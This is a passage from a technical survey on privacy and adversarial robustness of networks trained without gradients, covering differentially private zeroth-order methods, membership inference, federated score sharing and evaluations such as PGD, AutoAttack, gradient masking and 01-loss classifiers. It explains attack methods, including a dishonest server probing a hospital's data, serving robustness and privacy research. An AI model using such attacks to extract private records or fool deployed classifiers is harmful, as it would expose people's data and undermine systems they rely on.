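| CIFAR-10, trained from scratch | 54.2 | 48.2 | 86.3 | 49.0 |
| IMDB reviews, trained from scratch | 73.5 | 63.2 | 89.5 | 63.8 |
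| Tiny-ImageNet, fine-tuned | 38.0 | 27.9 | 52.9 | 28.6 |

Adding privacy lowers accuracy much less for the zeroth-order method than for gradient training, mainly because the zeroth-order method is less accurate to begin with. On CIFAR-10, private training lowered accuracy by 32 points with gradients and by less than 1 point without them, but the private gradient-trained network was still 6 points more accurate. The zeroth-order method can be more accurate when privacy is very strict. On IMDB at an ε of 0.1, DPZero reached 59.0% accuracy, while DP-SGD reached 50.0%, no better than guessing.

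Tang and colleagues found almost no difference between DP-ZO and DP-SGD when they fine-tuned language models with LoRA on 1,000 examples. With an ε of 1, a model with 13 billion weights scored 82.3 on reading comprehension with DP-ZO and 82.1 with DP-SGD. Adding data helped DP-SGD much more than DP-ZO. On another task, with an ε of 3, going from 10,000 to about 105,000 examples raised DP-SGD's accuracy from 80.5% to 87.4%, but DP-ZO's only from 79.3% to 79.9%.

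DP-ZO has a clear advantage under pure differential privacy, where δ is 0. The usual method adds Laplace noise, which has to be much larger for a long list of numbers than for a single one. At an ε of 4, DP-ZO scored 73.5 on reading comprehension. DP-SGD scored only 47.3 even at an ε of 15, close to the untrained model's 46.2.

Later methods have improved on DPZero. DP-AggZO, from 2025, measures several directions per step and clips each record's differences together. Ertan and colleagues cite results for a model with 6.7 billion weights and an ε of 2, in which DP-AggZO scored 82.9 on reading comprehension with 16 directions and DPZero scored 78.5. Gong and Li use gradients from public data to guide the search. Their best method reached 70.9% on CIFAR-10 at an ε of 0.1, compared with 64.8% for the best gradient-based method that used public data. Training on the public data alone gave 66.1%,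 so the private records contributed about 5 points.

Ertan and colleagues' own method caps membership inference at 50%, but with a weaker guarantee called PAC Privacy. They draw 128 random subsets of 1,000 records, so that each record is in half of them, and secretly pick one subset as the training set. At each step, they work out which way each subset would move the model along a random direction. In one version, the model always moves the way most subsets would move it, so its movement reveals nothing about which subset they picked. In one setting, the method reached about 90% accuracy on SST-2, while DPZero was at or near chance for every ε below 1.

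All 1,000 records still influence the model, and the guarantee doesn't limit what an outsider can learn about them as a group. If a hospital used all its patients as the 1,000 records, someone might still learn from the model that a certain person was a patient there. Nine attacks on the secret subset had median AUCs between 0.489 and 0.507, close to the 0.5 of random guessing, but neither these results nor the guarantee shows that membership in the full set of 1,000 is private.

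### Noise on fitness scores

An evolutionary algorithm that uses accuracy as fitness doesn't need clipping, because replacing one of *n* records changes accuracy by at most 1/*n*. Suppose a run scores 100 candidates in each of 50 generations, always on the full training set, and adds noise to all 5,000 scores. For a total ρ of 0.1, each score needs noise with a standard deviation of

(1/*n*) × √(5,000/0.2) ≈ 158/*n*

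This is about 1.3 for 120 iris flowers, 0.35 for 455 breast cancer cases and 0.0026 for 60,000 handwritten digits.

With 120 records, the noise is larger than the whole range of accuracy, from 0 to 1. A network with 95% accuracy would outscore one with 60% only 57% of the time. In a generation of 100 networks, the largest noise value would typically be about 3.3, so selection would depend mostly on the noise. With 60,000 records, a network with 95% accuracy would outscore one with 94% in 99.6% of comparisons. The small data sets used to test EONS therefore suit this method very poorly.

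The run could use less noise if it kept the scores secret and released only the winner of each generation. The exponential mechanism does this by picking each candidate with probability proportional to exp(ε₀*na*/2), where *a* is the candidate's accuracy. Each pick is ε₀-differentially private, however many candidates there are, and adds at most ε₀²/2 to ρ. If fifty picks share a total ρ of 0.1, ε₀ can be about 0.063. Each pick is then equivalent to adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.34 to each score for 120 records, or 0.0007 for 60,000.

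Even that is too much noise for the iris data. If one candidate had 95% accuracy and the other 99 had 60%, the best would be picked only about 4% of the time. The reduction in noise also depends on picking few parents. Picking 20 per generation would take 1,000 picks and raise the equivalent noise to 1.5, slightly more than when every score gets its own noise.

One of Gong and Li's methods, PAZO-S, uses a small selection step of this kind. It generates a few candidate updates from public data, adds noise to their losses on private data and picks the update with the lowest noisy loss. It then makes a randomly altered copy of that update and keeps whichever of the two has the lower noisy loss. PAZO-S therefore has only a few losses to protect at each step. On CIFAR-10 it reached 70.3% accuracy at an ε of 0.1.

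The algorithm must add the noise to the scores before ranking or standardizing them. Otherwise, one record could change the order of many candidates, or create large differences between standardized scores when the raw scores were almost equal. Once the scores are private, ranking them doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. The final choice of network and any stopping rule that uses private data must also rely on noisy scores.

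### Whether random search is private by itself

Tang and colleagues tested a version of the idea that evolution's random mutations could make added noise unnecessary. They planted easily detected artificial records in the fine-tuning data. The table gives the attack AUC.

| | No added noise | ε = 10 | ε = 4 | ε = 1 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroth-order | 0.714 | 0.588 | 0.556 | 0.545 | 0.532 |
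| Gradient-based | 1.000 | 0.719 | 0.615 | 0.550 | 0.548 |

Without added noise, zeroth-order training leaked much less than gradient-based training, and about as much as DP-SGD with an ε of 10. It still leaked far more than chance. Part of the difference may come from zeroth-order training fitting the training data less closely.

Gupta, Razaviyayn and Sharan (2025), in *On the Inherent Privacy of Zeroth Order Projected Gradient Descent*, proved that the search's randomness can't guarantee privacy in general. Their first result covers any gradient estimator that meets two conditions. It must return zero when the loss is zero everywhere. When the loss is a positive multiple of ‖*w*‖² and the weights *w* aren't zero, its probability of returning any particular value must be zero. The usual two-point estimator meets both conditions, as do one-sided and single-point estimators and averages of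 these. For every such estimator, there is a loss and a pair of data sets for which one update violates differential privacy for every finite ε and every δ below 1.

In their example, the loss is ‖*w*‖² times the average length of the records. If every record is zero, the loss is flat and the weights never move. If one record instead has length 1, the weights move with probability 1. An attacker who sees whether the weights moved can therefore tell which data set was used for training. The loss is described in the theorem as strongly convex, although it is flat for the first data set.

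Hiding the intermediate steps doesn't help if the attacker knows the starting weights. Gupta and colleagues proved the same result for any number of steps when the attacker sees only the final weights and the starting weights lie strictly inside the allowed region. They state the result for a linear loss, but their proof uses the quadratic loss above, which also requires nonzero starting weights.

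Their last result covers random starting weights drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation *s*. It applies to two-point and one-sided estimators and to averages of either kind. Each weight must stay between −*D* and *D*, with *D* > η*L*/(2*n*), where η is the step size and *L* the largest allowed slope of the loss. For some linear loss, *T* steps are then not (ε, δ)-differentially private whenever both of these hold:

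δ ≤ max(*T*^(−2/3), η*L*/(2*nD*))/48

ε ≤ min(η²*L*²*T*^(4/3)/(8*n*²*s*²), *D*²/(2*s*²)) + ln(√(2π)*L*η/(192*ns*))

With *n* = 1,000, η = 0.01, *L* = 100, *s* = 0.001 and *D* = 1, this rules out any ε up to about 1,246 after 1,000 steps, when δ is at most 0.0002. After 10 steps the limit on ε is negative, so the theorem doesn't rule out any ε.

The privacy loss grows because two-point estimates on a linear loss never point against the true gradient. In the earlier example of a mirrored pair, the estimate was 6 times the square of a random number, which can't be negative. One record's effect therefore adds up over the steps instead of averaging out.

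These worst cases use artificial losses, so they don't show that a typical network leaks training data. They also don't cover genetic algorithms, whose randomness may not protect data any better, especially if an attacker gets the random seeds that machines share.

Gupta and colleagues leave open whether random search can strengthen the effect of added noise. *Privacy Amplification in Differentially Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Hidden States* (2025) offers some support for the idea that it can. The paper proves an upper bound on privacy loss for smooth loss functions, and the bound levels off as training continues, provided that the noisy intermediate weights stay secret. The method isn't ready for fine-tuning language models.

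### Sending scores instead of gradients

In federated training, several clients, such as hospitals, train a shared model without sending their records to a central server. They usually send gradients or updated weights instead. In FedES, clients send only loss values for randomly altered copies of the model, using a shared seed as in distributed ES. In EvoFed, each client first trains its own copy with gradients, then reports how close the result is to each member of a shared random population. These values are therefore a compressed description of a gradient-based update.

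An eavesdropper without the seed can't tell which alterations the scores belong to, but the server can, so it can combine the scores into a gradient estimate. With 100 directions and a million weights, that estimate has a cosine similarity of about 0.01 with the true gradient, which makes it hard to reconstruct a record from one round. The estimate improves if the server collects scores over many rounds while the weights change little. For a network with only 1,000 weights, 1,000 precise loss differences along independent directions would recover nearly the whole gradient.

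A dishonest server could also choose the alterations itself. To find out whether a hospital used a certain patient's record, it could send two networks that differ only in their answer for that patient. If the accuracies the hospital reports for the two networks differ by one record, the patient is in the data. Attackers can also run membership inference on the finished model, as they can on any other model. Gupta and colleagues note that their result for a single update applies here too, so sharing zeroth-order updates with an untrusted server isn't differentially private without added noise.

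Each hospital could add noise to its scores before sending them, but a hospital with 120 patients would have to add noise of 1.3, the amount calculated above for 5,000 scores. If 500 such hospitals used encryption that reveals only the total of their scores, they could divide the noise among themselves. Their average accuracy over 60,000 patients would then need noise of only 0.0026.

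## Testing networks trained without gradients against adversarial examples

Networks trained without gradients often contain units whose outputs jump from one value to another. Standard methods for finding adversarial examples rely on gradients, so they fail on such units even when a tiny change to the input would fool the network. A fair test therefore has to distinguish a network that resists altered inputs from one that only lacks a usable gradient.

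### The order of the tests

1. Fix the allowed change before running any attack.
2. Measure clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered test images.
3. Run strong white-box attacks, which use the network's weights.
4. Run attacks that need only the network's outputs.
5. Design an attack for this particular network, and aim it at whatever made the earlier attacks fail.
6. Count an image as safe only if every attack failed on it, and report the share of images that are safe and correctly classified.

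The allowed change, written ε, is usually the most that any one number in the image may change, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. Some tests instead measure the whole change by its L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, so changing each by 8/255, or about 0.03, gives an L2 distance of about 1.7.

Every other figure is best read alongside clean accuracy. For example, with two classes of equal size, a network that ignores the image keeps 50% accuracy under any attack.

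### FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack

The attack on the panda photograph was the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It takes one step:

*x*′ = *x* + ε sign(∇*L*(*x*))

Here *x* is the image, *L* is the loss for the correct answer, and ∇*L*(*x*) is the list of its derivatives with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only whether each derivative is positive or negative, so every pixel changes by ε.

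One large step can miss, because the derivatives change as the image changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size α instead:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + α sign(∇*L*(*x*ₜ)))

If a step moves a pixel outside the allowed range, the projection Π moves it back to the nearest edge of that range. For example, if a pixel starts at 0.50, ε is 0.03 and α is 0.01, three upward steps take it to 0.53. A fourth would take it to 0.54, so Π puts it back to 0.53. PGD usually starts from a random point within the allowed range, and testers repeat it from several such points.

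In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested whether PGD's starting point affects its results. They ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses for each image were nearly the same. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. They also used adversarial training, in which networks are trained on adversarial examples, here those found by PGD. Their best CIFAR-10 network then classified 46% of images correctly under the strongest white-box attacks and more than 64% under weaker black-box ones. Accuracy is normally lower under white-box attacks because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can.

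Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack in 2020 so that testers would no longer have to tune PGD by hand. It runs four attacks. The first is a version of PGD that sets its own step size η and carries over a quarter of its previous move:

*z* = Π(*x*ₜ + ηₜ sign(∇*L*(*x*ₜ)))

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + 0.75(*z* − *x*ₜ) + 0.25(*x*ₜ − *x*ₜ₋₁))

The step size starts at 2ε and halves when progress stalls.

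The second attack uses the same update with a different loss. If a network is extremely confident, the derivatives of the usual cross-entropy loss are so small that a computer rounds them to zero. The replacement is a ratio of the scores that the network gives to the classes:

(*s*_wrong − *s*_right)/(*s*₁ − (*s*₃ + *s*₄)/2)

The numerator compares the score of a chosen wrong class with that of the right one. *s*₁, *s*₃ and *s*₄ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 makes the network look far more confident but leaves this ratio unchanged. The ratio needs at least four classes, so this part of AutoAttack can't run on a two-class problem.

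The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change to an image *x* that reaches the boundary between two classes. It approximates the difference *f* between their scores as linear near the image. Under this approximation, each pixel has to change by |*f*(*x*)| divided by the sum of the absolute derivatives of *f*. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no derivatives. It alters randomly placed square patches of the image and keeps an alteration if the network's scores get worse, much like an evolutionary algorithm with one parent and one offspring.

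### Why a step activation defeats gradient attacks

Suppose a unit has two inputs, with weights 1 and −1, and outputs +1 if the weighted sum is above zero and −1 otherwise. For the input (0.6, 0.5), the sum is 0.1 and the output is +1. An attacker who can change each input by 0.1 can change this to (0.5, 0.6), which gives a sum of −0.1 and an output of −1. Lowering the first input and raising the second by more than 0.05 each is enough to change the output.

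FGSM doesn't find this change. The output is flat on both sides of the jump, so its derivative at a sum of 0.1 is zero. The sign of zero is also zero, so the attack returns the original input. PGD repeats this zero step 20 times, and the first three parts of AutoAttack fail for the same reason. A tester who ran only these attacks would report perfect robustness for a unit that is easy to fool. This problem is called gradient masking, which means that adversarial examples exist but the attack can't obtain useful gradients.

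An attacker who knows about the step can get around it. *GenAttack* (2018) describes the usual method, which runs the real network forwards but computes derivatives as if the step passed its input through unchanged. In the example, this makes the derivatives of the output 1 and −1. Moving each input by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the output gives (0.5, 0.6), and the attack succeeds. Researchers train spiking networks with the same technique, called a surrogate gradient, but apply it to the weights instead of the input.

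An attacker can compute gradients directly through an evolved network if its units are smooth, but this is harder with the spiking and low-precision networks for which evolution is most often useful.

In *On the Trustworthiness of Spiking Neural Networks and Neuromorphic Systems*, Spyrou, Stratigopoulos and colleagues (2025) compared convolutional spiking networks with equivalent ordinary ones on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The spiking networks kept more of their accuracy under FGSM and PGD. They may be harder to fool, or the attacks may have used poor gradients. Results from FGSM and PGD alone don't show which explanation is right, and the study reports no gradient-free attack. Both kinds of network got their weights from gradient-based training, so an evolved spiking network could show the same advantage for reasons unrelated to evolution.

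Gradient masking can often be detected. It is likely if a white-box attack lowers accuracy less than a black-box attack does. It is also likely if accuracy stays above chance when the attack can change every pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1, because that is enough to turn every image the same plain gray.

### Attacks that need only the outputs

An attacker who can see the network's scores can estimate derivatives by making small changes to the input. *ZOO* (2017) describes an attack that does this for randomly chosen pixels. The estimates can be rough, since FGSM often works using only the sign of each derivative. But a very small change usually leaves a step unit's output the same, so the estimated slope is zero and the attack stalls, as PGD does.

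Evolutionary attacks avoid this by making larger changes. They keep a population of altered images, give each a fitness based on how far it moves the network's scores towards a wrong answer, then select and mutate. In the two-input example, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each input flips the answer about 24% of the time, which gives selection differences in fitness to act on. *GenAttack* uses a genetic algorithm, so masked gradients don't affect it.

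Two comparisons favor CMA-ES, the evolution strategy that learns which numbers to vary together. In *Evolution Attack On Neural Networks* (2019), Luo, Yang and colleagues found that CMA-ES worked better than a genetic algorithm, PGPE and a simpler evolution strategy. In *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies* (2021), it needed fewer queries on average than two other evolution strategies to attack three well-known image classifiers. None of those classifiers was adversarially trained, so the ranking may not hold for better-defended ones.

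Decision-based attacks need only the network's final answer. The Boundary Attack starts from an image that the network already gets wrong and moves it in small random steps towards the original, rejecting any step that makes the answer correct again. HopSkipJump, which is more efficient, moves to the boundary between right and wrong answers, tries many small random changes there, and averages them, with a weight of +1 for those that produce a wrong answer and −1 for the others. This is the evolution strategy's gradient estimate with a fitness of +1 or −1. It works even though the answer changes abruptly at the boundary, because the attack samples both sides. Dong and colleagues list evolutionary attacks that also use only labels, such as EvoIBA, which applies CMA-ES near the boundary, and SparseEvo, which evolves the choice of pixels to alter.

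The result of a decision-based attack is the distance to the closest adversarial example it found. A closer one may exist, so this result is only an upper limit on the true minimum distance, and stopping the attack early makes the network look more robust.

In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute network to imitate the target's outputs, runs a white-box attack on the substitute, and tries the resulting images on the target. This works when the two networks make similar mistakes. Masked gradients in the target don't block the attack, since the substitute can have smooth units, but the attack may fail simply because the substitute is a poor match for the target.

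### A network trained on its number of errors

Yunzhe Xue, Meiyan Xie and Usman Roshan at the New Jersey Institute of Technology have tested classifiers trained without gradients against many of these attacks. Their networks use the 01 loss, which is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong. With answers coded as +1 and −1, it is

(1/2*n*) × Σ(1 − sign(*yᵢ* *f*(*xᵢ*)))

where *yᵢ* is the correct answer for example *i* and *f*(*xᵢ*) is the network's output. A wrong answer adds 1/*n* to the loss and a right one adds nothing. In *Robust binary classification with the 01 loss* (Xue, Xie and Roshan, 2020), they noted that outliers affect this loss less than they affect the usual ones, and conjectured that it might also help against adversarial attacks.

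The network in *Towards adversarial robustness with 01 loss neural networks* (Xue, Xie and Roshan, 2020) has one hidden layer of 20 units, and every unit outputs only +1 or −1. The 01 loss and these sign activations have no useful derivatives, so Xue and colleagues trained the network by random coordinate search.

1. Start with random weights.
2. Draw a random 75% of the training images in each class.
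3. In the output unit, change randomly chosen weights by 0.17, one at a time. For each change, find the threshold that gives the fewest errors, and keep the best change.
4. Do the same for one randomly chosen hidden unit, testing 128 of its weights.
5. Count the errors on all the training images, and accept a change only if it reduced them.
6. Go back to step 2, for 1,000 rounds in all.

Like evolution, this gradient-free method tries variants and keeps those that score well, but it has no population or recombination. It improves a single network by changing one weight at a time, whereas an evolution strategy randomly perturbs all the weights. Its results are evidence about training without gradients, but only indirect evidence about genetic algorithms or evolution strategies.

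Different starting weights led to quite different networks, so Xue and colleagues trained 100 and took a majority vote.

### The comparison on airplanes and cars

Xue and colleagues compared this network with two others on the first two classes of CIFAR-10, airplanes and cars. One was a standard network with smooth sigmoid activations and cross-entropy loss. The other was a binarized network, which also has sign activations but can only have weights of +1 or −1. They trained both of these by gradient descent, using a smooth approximation to the sign function in the binarized network. All three had 20 hidden units and used a vote of 100.

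The table gives the smallest L2 distance at which each attack fooled each network on one test image.

| Attack | Sigmoid network | Binarized network | 01-loss network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 1.33 | 2.72 | 10.58 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.44 | 0.82 | 2.21 |

If spread evenly over the image, the HopSkipJump distances would change each pixel value by about 2, 4 and 10 of the 255 brightness steps.

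The two attacks gave such different distances that neither can be close to the true minimum for every network. HopSkipJump found an adversarial example for the 01-loss network at about a fifth of the distance the Boundary Attack had reported, and for the sigmoid network at a third. The attacks may have been less effective against the 01-loss network. Xue and colleagues also stopped both attacks after 100 iterations, because the binarized network took three days per image on one processor core. On the one image they tested at 10, 100 and 500 iterations, the relative distances for the sigmoid and 01-loss networks stayed the same, which is some reassurance.

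HopSkipJump results for four more images cover only the sigmoid and 01-loss networks.

| Image | Sigmoid network | 01-loss network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 2.42 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 1.15 | 4.86 |
| Average | 0.86 | 2.23 |

The 01-loss network needed a larger change on three of the four, though one of those differences was slight, and the last image accounts for more than half of the network's total. Five images are too few to estimate the usual difference.

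The transfer attack covered far more images. Xue and colleagues trained a substitute with sigmoid activations, cross-entropy loss and 200 units in each hidden layer, starting from 200 test images and adding adversarial ones over 20 rounds. With changes of up to 0.125 per input value, the 01-loss network classified about 40% of the altered images correctly, compared with close to 0% for the sigmoid and binarized networks. Random noise of the same size did much less damage, so the substitute had learned something useful for attacking all three networks.

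A gap of 40 points is much too large to be due to chance. But the 01-loss network's 40% accuracy is below the 50% that a network would get by ignoring the image, so the attack still did serious damage at this distortion.

### Whether coordinate search made the difference

Xue and colleagues suggested that the training method might explain the result, since both the binarized and the 01-loss network have sign activations. But these two networks also differ in their loss and in the precision of their weights. The vote may also have mattered. All three networks had 100 members, but voting changes little when the members agree. In another test by the same group, on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, a vote among 32 members raised the accuracy of 01-loss networks from 34.3% to 46.4%, while voting slightly lowered the sigmoid network's accuracy. The members of the 01-loss vote evidently make different mistakes,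 and an attack has to fool most of them at once.

The substitute is also a problem, because it had the same activations and loss as the sigmoid network, and similar networks tend to share adversarial examples. Xue, Xie and Roshan (2020) directly measured how misleading this can be in *On the transferability of adversarial examples between convex and 01 loss models*. They trained single models, including a linear 01-loss classifier with no hidden layer, on the same two classes and attacked them with changes of up to 0.0625. The table gives accuracy in percent.

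| Model attacked | Clean images | Adversarial images made for the sigmoid network | Adversarial images made for the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid network | 88.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Linear 01-loss classifier | 81.1 | 43.5 | 0.8 |
| 01-loss network | 84.2 | 63.7 | 66.9 |

The linear classifier looks fairly robust under the transfer attack, but a direct attack reduces its accuracy to 0.8%. Coordinate search on the 01 loss therefore gave the classifier a different boundary from the sigmoid network's, but no protection from an attacker who knew its weights.

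The 01-loss network did better under direct attack, but the attack was weak. For each hidden unit in turn, it pushed the image towards the other side of that unit's boundary, stopping if the network's answer changed. It did not search for a change that would flip several units together. Adversarial images made for a different network reduced accuracy slightly more than this white-box attack did. The difference was larger on the MNIST digits, where the 01-loss network kept 69.5% accuracy under the attack designed for it and 42.3% on images made for the sigmoid network. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that their attack may not be the most powerful one.

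Step activations might plausibly help a network resist attacks because a hidden unit's output changes only when its sum crosses the threshold. In a smooth network, any small change to the image slightly alters the hidden units' outputs, and these alterations can add up to a wrong answer. But training with the 0-1 loss does little to keep images far from a decision boundary, because an image just on the right side counts as correct, exactly like one far from it. Cross-entropy, by contrast, keeps rewarding a larger distance.

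Xue (2021) later ran a better-controlled comparison in *Gradient free sign activation zero one loss neural networks*, attacking four kinds of network with changes of up to 16/255, or about 0.063. One kind combined coordinate search with cross-entropy loss and ReLU activations, which keep positive sums unchanged and set negative ones to zero. PGD used 20 steps. The table gives accuracy on airplanes and cars when eight networks of each kind vote.

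| Activation and loss | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, cross-entropy | Backpropagation | 90.75% | 0.40% | 0.40% |
| ReLU, cross-entropy | Coordinate search | 89.45% | 10.30% | 0.15% |
| Sign, cross-entropy | Backpropagation with approximate derivatives | 87.90% | 0.95% | 0.10% |
| Sign, 01 loss | Coordinate search | 85.40% | 36.35% | 26.90% |

The first two rows differ only in the training method. Coordinate search seemed to help under FGSM, and Xue concluded that it defends against that attack better than gradient descent does. The advantage disappeared under PGD. The same happened across the 45 possible pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. In at least 42 of them, the ReLU network trained by coordinate search kept no more than 1.15% accuracy under PGD. Training without gradients was therefore not enough to make these networks robust.

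Sign activations alone weren't enough either, as the third row shows. Only the network that combined sign activations, 01 loss and coordinate search kept substantial accuracy under PGD. Training a sign network by coordinate search on cross-entropy would help show which part of that combination matters. The 26.9% may also be too high, because any gradient attack on this network needs a stand-in for the derivative of the step function, and a better stand-in could find more adversarial examples.

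The advantage also depended on the images. Xue repeated the tests on STL-10, which has larger pictures of similar objects. In at least 26 of its 45 pairs of classes, the 01-loss network did worse under PGD than the ordinary backpropagated one. On airplanes and birds, for example, its accuracy fell to 0.19%, compared with 3.12% for the backpropagated network. Xue suggests that 20 hidden units are too few for pictures with 27,648 numbers each.

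For convolutional networks, Xue had to use backpropagation again. Coordinate search trained the layers with sign activations one at a time, and backpropagation trained the later layers. Under FGSM, the resulting network was 79% accurate on images of airplanes and cars, compared with 53% for a sign network trained with approximate derivatives and 32% for a ReLU network. It took about 19 times as long to train as the ReLU network. These results apply to a mixed method, and they may overstate its robustness because FGSM is the same one-step attack that had exaggerated the robustness of the simpler networks.

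### Attacks on text classifiers

In *Accuracy of TextFooler black box adversarial attacks*, Xue and Roshan (2024) tested 01-loss networks on text. TextFooler finds the words that matter most to a classifier's answer and replaces them with words of similar meaning until the answer changes. They used film reviews from IMDB, business reviews from Yelp, single sentences from film reviews (MR), and news items about sport or world affairs (AG). Every model, including a random forest, which combines decision trees, was a vote of eight.

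The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack, in percent.

| Model | IMDB | Yelp | MR | AG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01-loss network | 82 / 51 | 85 / 54 | 74 / 14 | 99 / 93 |
| Binarized network | 83.8 / 21.5 | 85 / 32.3 | 73.2 / 5.8 | 99.1 / 75.6 |
| Sigmoid network | 85 / 0 | 87.3 / 0.2 | 75 / 2.3 | 99 / 51.4 |
| Random forest | 76.7 / 11 | 77.7 / 7.5 | 68.1 / 2.1 | 96.7 / 72.2 |

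The 01-loss network resisted attacks best on all four data sets, with nearly the same clean accuracy as the sigmoid and binarized networks. The attack also needed more queries against it, at 3,279 per IMDB review compared with 686 for the sigmoid network.

Xue and Roshan give a reason for the 01-loss network's resistance to TextFooler that has little to do with what the network learned. TextFooler identifies important words by measuring changes in the classifier's probabilities. The 01-loss network doesn't produce probabilities, so the researchers supplied the share of its eight members that voted for each answer, which can take only nine values. Replacing one word in a 200-word review will often leave all eight votes unchanged, so this black-box attack can't detect whether the word mattered, which is a form of masking. An attack that replaced several words at once, or used only the final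 answer, would be a fairer test. The random forest was also trained without gradients but kept only 11% accuracy on IMDB, which is another reason for caution about crediting the training method.

In the same study, Xue and Roshan accidentally tested how much a design detail can matter. They also built convolutional versions, which scan a text for patterns and combine the results from all positions. They usually averaged these results, but in a second version they added up only the positive ones, so that a few strong words would count as much in a long text as in a short one.

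| Convolutional network | IMDB, clean / attacked | AG, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 01 loss, average | 84.9 / 0.2 | 85.7 / 5.7 |
| 01 loss, sum of positives | 80.7 / 67.9 | 84.3 / 66.7 |
| Sigmoid, average | 86.9 / 0.3 | 86.9 / 3.3 |
| Sigmoid, sum of positives | 88.4 / 8.5 | 85.8 / 4.3 |

When the 01-loss network combined its results by averaging, it was about as easy to fool as the sigmoid network. Changing how it combined them raised its accuracy under attack on IMDB from 0.2% to 67.9%, with the same loss and sign activations. Comparisons of training methods could therefore be misleading if they don't account for how each network combines its results.

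Xue and Roshan also mention a public challenge to attack their CIFAR-10 models, which nobody had won by 2024. This result is hard to interpret without knowing how many skilled people tried.

### Networks with evolved weights

Adversarial tests of classifiers trained by a genetic algorithm or an evolution strategy are hard to find. Most research that combines evolution with adversarial examples uses evolution for something other than training the classifier, such as generating the attacks. In the defenses that Dong and colleagues survey, evolution "rarely replaces the underlying learning or security mechanism". It usually chooses training examples, loss functions or architectures for networks that are then trained in the usual way. Evolving the architecture gives little protection by itself. *Adversarial Robustness Assessment of NeuroEvolution Approaches* (2022) reports that the accuracy of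 such networks usually falls to or near zero under white-box attack.

The closest work is on control policies, the networks that choose actions for robots and other machines. Researchers do evolve the weights of these networks for robustness, and Dong and colleagues describe several examples. SNES and SMC-ES both use evolution strategies and score each candidate partly on whether it satisfies safety requirements in simulation. SERL combines neuroevolution with reinforcement learning to produce flight controllers that keep working after a fault. LyEvO evolves policies that should remain safe when they move from a simulator to a real machine.

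These methods address faults, changed conditions and violations of stated limits. An adversarial attack instead searches for the most damaging small change to what the controller observes at each moment. A controller can handle a broken actuator or random sensor noise and still fail when every sensor reading shifts slightly in the worst direction. The robustness scores of the two robot controllers described earlier fell slightly after evolutionary refinement, so those results don't suggest a general benefit either.

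A tester could attack a controller by searching at every step for the change to its observation, within a fixed size limit, that makes its preferred action least likely. The tester would then compare total scores over many episodes with and without the attack. Projected gradient descent (PGD) can carry out the search if the controller has smooth units. The comparison should also include random changes of the same size, to separate fragility under noise from fragility under attack.

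An evolution strategy favors networks that still score well when their weights change at random, and Qiu and colleagues suggested that such networks should also resist adversarial attacks. A rough calculation for one unit in the first layer shows why the protection may be small. Suppose the unit receives the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image, with a typical size of 0.5, and its weights have an average size of 0.01. Random changes to the weights with a standard deviation of 0.002, the value that Zhang and colleagues used on handwritten digits, typically shift the unit's weighted sum by 0.002 × 0.5 × √3,072, or about 0.055. An attacker who moves every input by 8/255 in the worst direction shifts the sum by 8/255 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96.

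The attack therefore moves the sum about 17 times as far as the training noise did. Random changes largely cancel, so their effect grows with the square root of the number of inputs, while the attacker's changes all push the sum in the same direction. A larger mutation size would narrow the gap, but closing it with these numbers would require a size of about 0.035, more than three times the average weight. A network would have great difficulty learning anything under that much noise.

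## Architectures found by evolution and trained by gradients

Several groups have used evolution to choose an image classifier's architecture and backpropagation to set its weights. The resistance of these networks to altered images is evidence about their design, but it can't show whether training without gradients helps. Their units have usable derivatives, so an attacker can run projected gradient descent (PGD) on them directly.

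### Networks evolved for accuracy alone

In *Adversarial Robustness Assessment of NeuroEvolution Approaches*, Inês Valentim, Nuno Lourenço and Nuno Antunes of the University of Coimbra attacked published CIFAR-10 networks found by two evolutionary methods, DENSER and NSGA-Net. DENSER evolves a sequence of layers and the training settings, while NSGA-Net searches for accurate networks that need little computation. Neither method optimizes for robustness, and none of the networks had defenses.

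The researchers used two limits on the attacker. One allowed each number in the image to change by up to 8/255. The other allowed an L2 distance of 0.5, or about 2/255 per number if spread evenly. The table gives accuracy in percent for WRN-28-10, which is a hand-designed network, and for three of the five evolved networks. The columns between "Clean" and "L2" use the 8/255 limit.

| Network | Weights (millions) | Clean | FGSM | FGSM, 10 random starts | 50 steps | L2, strongest attack |
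|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 (hand-designed) | 36.5 | 94.8 | 28.9 | 11.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| DENSER | 10.8 | 93.7 | 16.4 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 18.1 |
| NSGA-Net, evolved connections | 3.4 | 96.3 | 35.1 | 9.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NSGA-Net, evolved cells | 4.1 | 98.0 | 55.1 | 26.9 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Under the strongest attacks, every evolved network's accuracy fell below 0.25%, except DENSER's under the L2 limit. Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2024), in *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE*, later attacked the same DENSER network with three versions of PGD from AutoAttack, and its accuracy fell below 0.45% under each. The new attacks used the network's raw scores, while the original network converted its scores to probabilities in its last layer. When a network is very confident, working from probabilities can make the gradient extremely small. An attack that uses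 only the sign of each derivative can still work, but an L2 attack may barely change the input if the software adds a small constant to the gradient's length before dividing by it. This would explain why DENSER looked robust only under the L2 limit.

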